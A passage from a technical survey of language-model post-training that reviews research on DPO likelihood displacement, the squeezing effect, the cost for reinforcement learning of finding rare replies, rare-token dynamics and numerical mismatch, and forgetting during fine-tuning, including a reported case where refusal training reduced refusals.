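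Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether base probability adds anything, in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They trained the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B further on 52 million tokens of chemistry text, and measured its loss before and after on 50,000 examples from its earlier fine-tuning data. A low loss means that the model assigns the text a high probability. The model forgot more on examples to which its base model had assigned a low probability.

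Those examples might have been the ones the fine-tuned model had learned least well, so Feng and colleagues compared examples on which it had the same loss. Forgetting was still only about a quarter as large for examples familiar to the base model as for unfamiliar ones. The pattern also held within individual data sources, so differences between sources, such as mathematics and chat, do not explain it. Two replies can therefore be equally likely under the trained model but differ in how well they last, and base probability gives some indication of which will last better. However, the comparison covers average loss over whole replies, not margins or decisions such as refusal. Familiar examples may also differ from unfamiliar ones in ways the matching did not control for.

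A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. Feng and colleagues pretrained small models with different amounts of music text mixed in, trained them all on music until they stopped improving, and then trained them on chemistry. The models were almost equally good at music before the chemistry training, but those pretrained on more music text lost less of that ability during it. The benefit also appeared in most of the tests with 1-billion-parameter models, though in one, early exposure to instruction data did not noticeably improve retention.

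Their explanation comes from a simplified linear network. Early exposure to music lets the network form features that only the music task uses, and chemistry training doesn't change them. Without early exposure, the network has to learn music by altering features that other tasks share, and later training overwrites those changes. The two networks can perform equally well even though they store the skill differently. These features are part of the trained model's state, so the result is compatible with the argument from identical weights, but they can't be detected from the trained probability or the margin. Until developers can measure the features directly, the base model's loss remains a useful clue to how long a behaviour will last.

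## Whether direct preference optimization raises the replies it is meant to raise

All four positions assume that training raises the probability of the replies it favours. DPO, one of the most common ways to train on preferences, often lowers that probability. Its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected replies, so both can become less likely even as the loss falls.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred reply a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1. Two very different trained models can then have the same loss (with β at 0.1):

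| Model | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | All other replies | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| Trained model 1 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.192 | 0.52 |
| Trained model 2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.52 |

Both trained models make the preferred reply 100 times as likely as the rejected one. But the second model has halved the preferred reply's probability, and nine times in ten it will write neither of these replies. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out more generally that the loss does not directly limit where the remaining probability goes.

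Direct preference optimization can make the preferred reply less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability of the preferred replies fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected replies from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6, while a typical preferred reply became about 10²⁶ times less likely. Few developers would train for so long, but 33 points of the 61-point fall in the preferred replies' log-probability had already occurred by epoch 100.

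### Why both replies can fall

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out what a single small training step does. Let g_w be the direction in which a change of weights raises the preferred reply's log-probability fastest, and g_l the same for the rejected reply. DPO moves the weights along g_w − g_l, so

```
change in log p(y_w)  ∝  ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l
change in log p(y_l)  ∝  g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²
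```

Suppose the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies are g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), so their dot product is 2. A small training step along g_w − g_l changes the preferred reply's log-probability by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected reply's by 2 − 5 = −3, in units of the step size. Both fall, but the gap between them grows by 2. In general the gap grows by ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. The preferred reply is most likely to fall when the two replies are alike, because a change of weights that lowers one then tends to lower the other.

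Jian and colleagues also claim that the preferred reply never loses more probability than the rejected one, but this doesn't follow. If the preferred reply falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the rejected one from 0.01 to 0.001, the preferred reply loses far more, yet the ratio between them rises from 90 to 600.

### When "No" gave way to "Yes"

Several papers had already reported that preferred replies become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues started the inquiry into what this means for alignment with a result in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They looked for where the lost probability goes, starting with the simplest possible case, in which each prompt asked whether the model would make a certain statement and the model answered with one token. After brief supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the preferred token's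 largest fall in probability at any stage of training, averaged over up to ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo, 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", other forms of "no" |
| Gemma, 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
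| Llama 3, 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3, 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless. The dangerous shifts happened when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never".

The reversal was also brief. In the OLMo runs that trained the model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average by the fifth step. By the 25th step, the probability of a lower-case "no" had risen by 0.90, and at the end nearly all the probability was on forms of "no". But ordinary training uses each pair only a few times, so it could stop during such a reversal.

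Razin and colleagues explain the reversal through the vectors that a model uses to score tokens. One vector represents the text so far, each possible next token has its own vector, and a token's score is the dot product of the two. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction removes what the two words share, including most of their negative meaning.

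Suppose each token's vector has two numbers, the first for negation and the second for plainness. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, −1) and "Yes" (−2, 2). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2), and a step in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 5 and raises that of "Yes" by 6. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but only the score of "Yes" rises. The real vectors have a similar geometry. In Gemma, the difference between "No" and "Never" had a length of only 0.16 along the vector for "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it.

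For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

```
CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²
```

H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each reply. The score has the same form as Jian and colleagues' condition, with the sign reversed and internal vectors in place of gradients. In tests on groups of 512 pairs from a standard preference dataset, a higher score always meant a larger fall in the probability of the preferred replies, and training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised that probability. The number of edits separating the two replies did not predict the fall.

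### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model ranked the replies when both were of the same kind. Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

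On the training prompts, one epoch of DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. No part of the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety doesn't explain the drop. Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate at which training remained stable, and a lower rate might have reduced refusals less.

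This strongly supports the criticism that such training is hard to predict. Every pair was sensibly labelled and the loss improved, yet the model became less safe on the prompts it had trained on. IPO, which also rewards only the gap, produced displacement too. The criticism applies less directly to methods that sample new replies during training and score them, because a harmful reply that became common would receive a low score.

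The proposed remedy is to filter the data with a length-adjusted version of CHES. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, roughly 18 out of 370, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

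Even after filtering, the average log-probability of the preferred replies fell by 45.7 for Gemma and 27.7 for Llama, compared with 59.2 and 48.1 without the filter. With the fine-tuning term it rose by 20.2 and 28.6, but that method did not produce the most refusals. After filtering, much of the lost probability presumably went to refusals worded differently.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way for preferred replies to lose probability, which they call the squeezing effect. When training pushes down an unlikely token, most of the probability goes to the token that was already most likely.

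It comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. A step that lowers one token's log-probability subtracts from that token's score, but it also adds to each token's score an amount proportional to its probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most. The table shows the result of one large step (size 1) on four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
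|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.7% | 88.5% |
| B | 7% | 3.2% | 8.2% |
| C | 2% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D, which had a probability of only 1%, more than halves the probabilities of B and C. If B is the start of a good reply, training against a mistake the model hardly ever made also makes that reply less likely. Pushing down A, the most likely option, raises the probabilities of all the others.

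DPO also pushes the preferred reply up. At the first token where the two replies differ, both pushes act on the same probabilities, and the additions that cause squeezing cancel out. They might not cancel at later tokens, because the replies have diverged by then. Squeezing therefore can't explain the experiments with one-token answers, but it can affect long replies.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the preferred replies, the rejected replies and rephrasings of both all became less likely. Meanwhile, the total log-probability of the tokens the model ranked first at each position of the preferred reply rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. The model was therefore growing more confident in what it already tended to produce, good or bad. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why some models start to repeat phrases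 after DPO.

The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on the rejected replies as well as the preferred ones before DPO begins, so that DPO no longer lowers the probability of replies that are already very unlikely. This made the model slightly worse at first, but after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT chose its replies over the ordinary model's 69% of the time, and Claude chose them 60% of the time.

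DPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between the chosen and rejected replies grows, which partly limits how hard it pushes the rejected reply down. But *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the rejected reply also gets rarer during training, which strengthens the squeeze. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that the reduced weight often doesn't limit the push enough when the rejected reply was already implausible, and attributes the problem to this unregulated push rather than to preference optimization itself.

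Jian and colleagues also conclude from their analysis that the lost probability goes mainly to the model's most likely reply. They trained a small Qwen model on correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12, leaving its most likely reply out of both sets. The correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but the omitted reply also became more likely. On school mathematics problems, DPO lowered the same model's accuracy from 44.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 35.4%. Their own method, which continues fine-tuning on good replies during preference training, reached 49.3%.

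### Pairs the model wrote itself

Training on replies the model generated itself (on-policy data) should reduce squeezing. The model usually assigns fairly high probability to its own replies, so lowering the probability of a rejected one resembles lowering A in the table. Ren and Sutherland give this as a reason DPO often works better with on-policy pairs.

But the pairs that made Llama 3 less safe were on-policy. Two samples from one model tend to be alike, and similarity between the replies in a pair causes displacement through the model's internal vectors. When Razin and colleagues used refusals and harmful answers written by a variety of other models, the preferred replies became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop. That run also used a learning rate five times lower, so the change of data may not fully explain the result. On-policy pairs address one cause of displacement but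 can worsen the other, unless the developer selects pairs whose replies clearly differ.

In experiments for *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that better preferred replies consistently improved the model, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. They also show that if the preferred replies stay fixed and the model keeps generating new rejected ones, DPO essentially becomes supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies. They caution that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable.

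### Anchors and floors

Another approach changes the loss so that it no longer depends on the gap alone. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines three terms. The first, an anchor, rewards the preferred reply's log-probability, as supervised fine-tuning does. The second, a floor, penalizes the model when tokens of the rejected reply become very unlikely, on the grounds that rejected replies often contain good grammar and sound partial reasoning. The third widens the gap only until it reaches a set size.

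The floor takes effect gradually below a probability of about 0.29. With the default settings, a rejected token at 0.001 receives a penalty roughly 550 times that of one at 0.5. The next table compares SLIME with DPO on two tests of chat quality, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

| Model | Fine-tuning only | DPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 4.56 / 7.5 | 4.92 / 11.1 | 5.49 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 5.40 / 32.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.93 / 39.8 |
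| Gemma 3, 4B | 4.71 / 7.6 | 5.15 / 11.8 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

SLIME scored highest in every comparison on MT-Bench, but on Arena-Hard its differences from DPO were within the margin of error. Removing the anchor lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, and removing the floor lowered it to 5.74, so the anchor seems to matter more. All the models were small and trained on the same dataset, and none of the tests measured refusals. The floor may be a poor fit for safety training, where a developer may want "Sure" to become extremely unlikely as the first token of a reply to a dangerous request.

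*ACPO* (2026) restrains the preferred and rejected replies unequally in models that handle images and text. Under ordinary DPO, the preferred reply's reward, measured as its gain over the reference model, rose and then declined after about 1,000 steps. Under ACPO it stayed high, and training acted mostly on the rejected reply. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of distance. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still described displacement as a critical issue.

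Weakening the push against rejected replies may make DPO work less well on unfamiliar prompts. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this push is part of why DPO outperforms supervised fine-tuning on such prompts. That would fit Yang and Yeung's experiment, where DPO succeeded and supervised fine-tuning failed.

### Whether a rare starting point is to blame

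Displacement depends more on how training moves probability than on how rare the wanted reply was. In OLMo, "No" had a probability of 0.85 just before its largest fall, and the refusals that Llama 3 lost were replies it had generated itself. Squeezing is worst when the *rejected* reply is unlikely. A developer who trained only towards replies that are likely under the base model could still run into both displacement and squeezing.

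*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) argues that if the reference model gives a preferred reply almost no probability, that alone makes the ratio in the loss enormous, and the training signal vanishes. This can't be true at the start of training, when the trained model and the reference are identical. The ratio is then exactly 1 however rare the reply is, and every pair has the same weight of 0.5.

A weaker version of the argument holds. Suppose β is 0.5, the preferred reply's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, and the rejected reply's probability doesn't change. The pair's weight falls to about 0.01, so DPO almost stops training on it, although the model still gives the preferred reply only 1% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning has no weight that shrinks in this way, which is a good reason to use it first when the preferred reply is rare.

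## Whether reinforcement learning can find and reinforce rare replies

The RLHF formula gives the end point of training but leaves out the cost of finding a rare reply among the model's own samples. That cost depends on how reinforcement learning updates the model, and the usual method is the policy gradient. The model writes a reply y, a checker or reward model gives it a reward r, and the update moves the weights in the direction that raises the reply's log-probability fastest:

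```
new weights = old weights + η · r · ∇ log p(y)
```

Here η is the step size. If r is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, wrong replies change nothing, and a correct reply that the model never writes doesn't enter the calculation. GRPO compares each reply's reward with its group's average, so it also makes failures less likely when another reply in the group succeeded. If all the replies in a group fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Some methods penalise failures even then, which can make an unseen reply slightly more likely because the probability taken from the failures moves to other replies, but nothing directs that probability to the correct reply.

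### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, worked out how the cost of this search depends on the base model. Suppose the base model gives the right reply a probability of α, and the developer wants to raise it to 1 − ε. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of replies that the checker has to score grows as

```
( 1/α + 1/ε ) / γ²
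```

where γ measures how clearly the model's internal features separate each right token from the wrong ones. With α at 0.001 and ε at 0.01, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 100, so the rarity of the reply accounts for most of the cost.

Reinforcement learning becomes infeasible when the base model does no better than chance. If there are k possible tokens and the reply is N tokens long, random guessing produces the right reply with a probability of 1 in k^N. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe such a reply as outside the base model's support, although its probability is never exactly zero. In their test task, k was 32 and N was 128, so k^N was about 10¹⁹³. They also prove that, in the worst case, no other method that scores only finished replies can avoid this problem. Better pretraining doesn't solve it either, because pretraining on enough examples to beat chance on the hardest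 prompts would also let the base model answer nearly all of them correctly.

The barrier disappears if a checker scores the reply after every token. The model can then find the first right token, keep it and look for the second, so the worst case grows with N times k, or 4,096 in the test task. The number of tries now depends on the probability of the least likely token in the right reply, rather than on the product of all the tokens' probabilities. In the earlier example, every token in a 200-token reply has a base probability of 0.9. If that is the only right answer, a model scored on finished replies has to write about 1.4 billion of them to produce it once, but with a check after each token it finds nearly every token on the first try. Such checks help much less when a single token makes the reply rare. If a refusal depends on one word with a probability of 0.001, the model still needs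 about a thousand tries to find it.

Their experiment matched the theory. For four of the 32 kinds of prompt, the right reply began with a probability below 10⁻¹². Training on finished replies for 4,000 steps improved none of these four, while step-by-step rewards raised their average. They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on MATH500 and found that neither solved any of the hardest problems. This is weaker evidence, because 64 attempts per problem can easily miss a success rate of one in a thousand.

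The proofs cover a linear model, in which only the final layer learns, and they assume that each prompt has exactly one correct reply. Real prompts usually have many correct replies, and the combined probability of all the acceptable wordings may be far above chance. The step-by-step results also assume a checker that is always right, and no such checker exists for honesty or good judgment.

### How many successes a run needs

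Reinforcement learning has to find a rare reply more than once to reinforce it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes it needs, using a puzzle world where they controlled everything the base model had learned. In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the exit from a room, and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally works four times in five. In some games the lock has changed and only the hammer works, but a failed key looks the same in both cases. If 5% of locks have changed, one failure raises the chance of a changed lock to 21%, and a second to 57%. The hammer is the better choice when that chance is above 44%, so a good player tries the key up to twice and switches to the hammer if both attempts fail.

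The researchers generated 9 million games for each set of training data and trained models with 1.3 million to 85 million parameters from scratch. They could make the switch to the hammer as rare as they liked by changing the games. They then applied GRPO, rewarding the models for leaving the room in time.

Nine of ten runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in one in 23 of the training-game decisions made after two failures, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in at most one in 232. In those 90 runs, training also cut the switch's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

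Learning was nearly all or nothing. The test covered nine kinds of obstacle. In 138 of the 210 runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool on none of them, in 53 on all nine, and in 19 on only some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle, yet the probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. So an action can become common in a setting where it was never sampled, if training reinforces the same skill elsewhere.

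The expected number of winning groups best predicted whether a run would learn. A group won if at least one of its attempts used the new action and succeeded. The researchers could compute the expected number from the base model before training. About 35 expected winning groups gave a run an even chance of learning, 10 gave it one chance in ten, and 80 gave it nine in ten. The number of successful attempts predicted learning less well, because a second success in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts in total, nine of ten runs learned with groups of 4 or 16 attempts, but only one of ten did with groups of 256.

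Suppose the same threshold applied to a language model that gives a wanted reply with a probability of 0.001, in groups of eight:

```
chance that a group contains a success:   1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%
groups needed to expect 35 of them:       35 / 0.008 ≈ 4,400
```

That is about 35,000 replies, compared with the 3,000 that give a 95% chance of seeing the wanted reply at least once. A developer could feasibly generate that many. A reply with a probability of one in a million would take about 4.4 million groups, which few developers could feasibly generate.

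These figures only illustrate the scale, since the threshold comes from very small models in an artificial world. It also depended on the training recipe, rising by about half with a KL penalty and doubling or tripling with a lower learning rate. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried the puzzles on OLMo 3 7B, but the model couldn't play whole games reliably enough to train.

A failed run can simply have been too short. With four or eight times the training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before, almost exactly as predicted from the count. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised successful runs from one in ten to ten in ten. Restarting from the base model wasted progress, so splitting a fixed amount of training into eight fresh starts cut successes from nine in ten to three in ten. Near the threshold, two runs with identical settings can end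 with opposite behaviour, which supports the worry that training on rare replies is hard to predict. But the uncertainty is about whether the run will work at all, which a developer can check afterwards.

### What training adds and what it loses

In larger models, too, reinforcement learning tends to strengthen what already succeeds. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave trained models and their starting models hundreds or thousands of attempts at each question and recorded whether any attempt succeeded. The table shows how many questions were solved by both models, by only the trained model, and by only the starting model.

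| Trained model | Both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2, 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more solvable questions than it gained, though the difference was tiny for the largest. Success on a single attempt rose, sometimes by a lot. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but both the trained model and its starting model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the same trained model improved from 4% to 28% on one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts it solved only 30%, while the starting model solved 40%.

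Some of these changes are luck. A model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average has only a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts, so the question can look gained or lost even when the success rate hasn't changed. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL v2 lost more than three questions for each one it gained.

Lucky guesses are harder to rule out, because the checker may look only at the final answer. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would almost certainly give the right one at least once in 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues found that trained models concentrate on fewer answers, so they have fewer chances to be right by accident. The starting model may therefore never really have solved some of the lost questions.

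Other evidence suggests that at least part of the loss is real. On the AIME 2024 questions that the base model solved but ProRL did not, the geometric mean probability per token of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, fell from about 0.81 under the base model to 0.72 under ProRL. It also fell on questions that neither the base model nor ProRL solved, as one would expect if training had narrowed the range of reasoning in general.

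Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same problems with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO. Fine-tuning kept or increased the number of questions the model solved within 256 attempts on all six tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, DAPO led 41% to 36% with one attempt, but fine-tuning led 67% to 55% with 256. Earlier comparisons found that reinforcement learning changes far fewer tokens than fine-tuning does, so changing few tokens evidently doesn't guarantee that a model keeps the base model's range of solutions.

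Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. An update on one problem also changes the probability of solutions to other problems, and the size of the change depends on the dot product of their gradients. The same is true of the two replies in a DPO pair. The model samples correct solutions mostly to problems it can already solve, so most of the useful signal comes from those problems, and solutions to others can lose probability as a side effect. In their runs, single-attempt accuracy kept rising, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. A KL penalty didn't prevent this.

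One remedy is to train only on problems that the model seldom solves, with an extra term in the training objective to preserve its earlier solutions. When this was tried on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of problems it solved within many attempts rose throughout training. This counts against the simplest version of staying with likely replies, because training that mainly reinforces common successes can make a model lose rarer ones that the base model could already produce.

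### Damping rare tokens and protecting them

Two studies of individual tokens seem to support opposite recommendations. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, argue that rare tokens have too much influence on training. When the model samples a token with probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the softmax scores is 1 − p for the token's own score and −q for the score of each other token, where q is that other token's probability. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the gradient's length is between about 1 − p and 1.41 × (1 − p). A sampled token with a probability of 0.01 therefore has roughly a hundred times as large an effect on the weights as one with a probability of 0.99.

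Each update averages over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the rare ones can outweigh the rest. Yang and colleagues found that updating a model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of common tokens more than updating it using only common tokens did. Of the tokens above 0.75 that training was supposed to make more likely, slightly fewer than half became more likely.

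They tried two remedies. One multiplies each token's update by a weight that is smaller for less likely tokens, down to about 0.7 for the rarest in their main experiment. The other updates on the rare tokens first and then on the common ones, so the second update can correct some of the side effects of the first. Using both improved a small Qwen model's performance on logic puzzles by 46%. The gains on mathematics were about one percentage point or less.

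Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that training needs to preserve some rare tokens, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which can start a new line of reasoning. GRPO lowers their probability when they appear in replies that fail, until the model uses them mainly where they are already nearly certain. The model then stops exploring and its scores level off.

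Encouraging randomness in general made matters worse, because it also raised the probability of irrelevant words such as "cost". On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it cut average accuracy in mathematics from 48.6% to 23.3%. Huang and colleagues noticed that useful rare tokens had consistently higher average probabilities than irrelevant ones. Their method treats any token with less than 2% of the top token's probability as noise. It counteracts the fall in a rare token's probability only if the token meets this threshold and appeared in a reply that scored below average.

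With this protection, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 60.2% on five mathematics tests, compared with 57.4% for ordinary GRPO and 57.5% for the best alternative. These are each method's best scores during training, so the comparison may favour methods whose scores fluctuate. In a separate test, removing the noise filter made training collapse, which is stronger evidence that not every rare token is worth protecting.

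The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Both concern a token's probability under the model in training, which matches its probability under the base model only at the start of a run that begins from the base model. Damping weakens downward pushes on rare tokens as well as upward ones, so it should give "wait" some of the protection that Huang and colleagues want. The drawback is that it also weakens the push on rare tokens that training should make more likely, by about 30% at most with the weights used for the puzzles. Neither study tested refusals or other conduct, where the developer may want to make a rare word such as "cannot" common.

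### When two programs disagree about a token

Rare tokens also cause a numerical problem. Reinforcement learning usually relies on two programs, a fast one that generates the replies and a more precise one that computes the updates. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The updates are therefore based on samples from a slightly different distribution than the one being trained, and training sometimes collapses as a result.

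Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, derive a limit on this disagreement. If rounding changes each token's score by at most e, the two programs' log-probabilities for a token with probability p differ by at most about

```
2 · e · (1 − p)
```

With e at 0.01, the limit is 0.0002 for a token at 0.99 and 0.02 for a token at 0.001. The errors are also biased, because the fast program is more likely to pick a rare token when rounding happens to raise that token's probability. The rare tokens it samples therefore tend to be ones whose probability it has overestimated, and these errors add up over a long reply.

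Their remedy is to let the model choose at each step only among tokens with at least about two millionths of the top token's probability. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training collapsed early without any correction but stayed stable with this cut-off. Combined with a method that ignores tokens on which the programs disagree too much, the cut-off raised the best score on the 2025 AIME problems by 27% relative to the uncorrected run. It still leaves a one-in-a-thousand token available, so it would rarely exclude behaviour a developer could hope to find by sampling.

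The experiment supports the cut-off better than the formula does. The formula gives nearly the same limit for a token with a probability of 0.1 (1.8e) as for one with a probability of one in a million (2e). It separates confident choices from all others, but gives no particular reason to set the cut-off at two millionths.

In September 2026, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, looked again at where the disagreement comes from. They measured it as a difference d in log-odds between the two programs and found that its size barely depended on how confident the model was. The factor 1 − p appears only when one converts this difference into the ratio of the two probabilities, which developers use to correct each token's update:

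```
ratio = p + (1 − p) · exp(d)
```

If d is 0.5, the ratio is 1.006 for a token with probability 0.99 and 1.64 for a token with probability 0.01. The same underlying disagreement therefore looks negligible for the likely token and serious for the unlikely one.

The largest disagreements came from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can make the two programs send a token through different subnetworks, and the probabilities they compute may then differ widely. In a model without such routing, the differences in probability stayed close to zero.

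Large ratios make training unstable, so developers often cap them at a fixed value such as 2. Yu and colleagues point out that a fixed cap mainly affects rare tokens, since only their ratios move far from 1. They replaced it with a cap of 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This allows a ratio of about 3.3 for a token with probability 0.01 but only 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. With this cap, a small Qwen mixture-of-experts model averaged 34.8% on five mathematics tests, compared with 31.0% with no correction and 31.4% with a fixed cap of 2. The best rival method scored only slightly lower, at 34.2%. They also tried a much tighter fixed cap, which affected about as many tokens as the new one, but mostly rare ones. The average then fell to 8.9%, below the 28.9% the model had scored before training.

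This makes it doubtful that rare tokens inherently cause numerical problems, and shows that a crude correction aimed at them can ruin a training run. The difficulty should also fade as training succeeds. Once a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.99, the upper limit on the disagreement is about a hundred times smaller, however rare the token was in the base model.

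## Whether training on unlikely tokens damages what the model already knows

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that makes a rare token common in one kind of reply can also change replies to unrelated prompts. Researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. If training on unlikely tokens causes more forgetting than training on likely ones, teaching behaviour that depends on them will do more damage to the model's other abilities, which tests of that behaviour won't measure.

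### Why a rare target pushes harder

In both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the push on a token grows with 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. But reinforcement learning has to sample a rare token before it can push on it, while fine-tuning trains on the token every time the example comes up. In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) express this difference as a reward. Fine-tuning on outside text is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/p for the target and zero for anything else, so a target with probability 0.001 gets a reward of 1,000.

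How the rest of the probability is distributed also matters. Take two positions where the target has a probability of 0.01. At the first, a single rival has 0.99, and at the second, 99 rivals have 0.01 each. The gradients with respect to the scores have lengths of about 1.40 and 0.99, so the first is only about 40% larger. But training has to close a log-odds gap of 4.6 before the target becomes the top token at the first position, while at the second the target is already tied for the top. At the first position, nearly all the probability the target gains also comes from one prediction, which the model may need elsewhere.

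A larger update is more likely to damage an unrelated reply but doesn't guarantee damage, since the dot product of the gradients for the training example and the unrelated reply may still be close to zero. The learning rate also matters because it scales every update.

### Leaving out or weakening the unlikely tokens

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested the simplest remedy, which is to leave unlikely tokens out of the loss. They fine-tuned instruction-following models on a few hundred Python problems and excluded tokens whose perplexity (1 divided by the token's probability) was above a cut-off. The cut-off was usually 2.5, which excluded every token with a probability below 0.4, including many that were not especially rare. The table shows the relative change in Gemma 2 2B's scores, first on other tasks (mathematics,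 science questions and database queries), then on the Python problems.

| Tokens left out | Other tasks | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2% | −25.2% |
| Below 0.001 (6% of tokens) | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Below 0.1 (15%) | −0.7% | −10.4% |
| Below 0.4 (24%) | +0.4% | 0.0% |
| A random quarter | −8.6% | −15.6% |
| The most predictable quarter | −7.9% | −18.7% |

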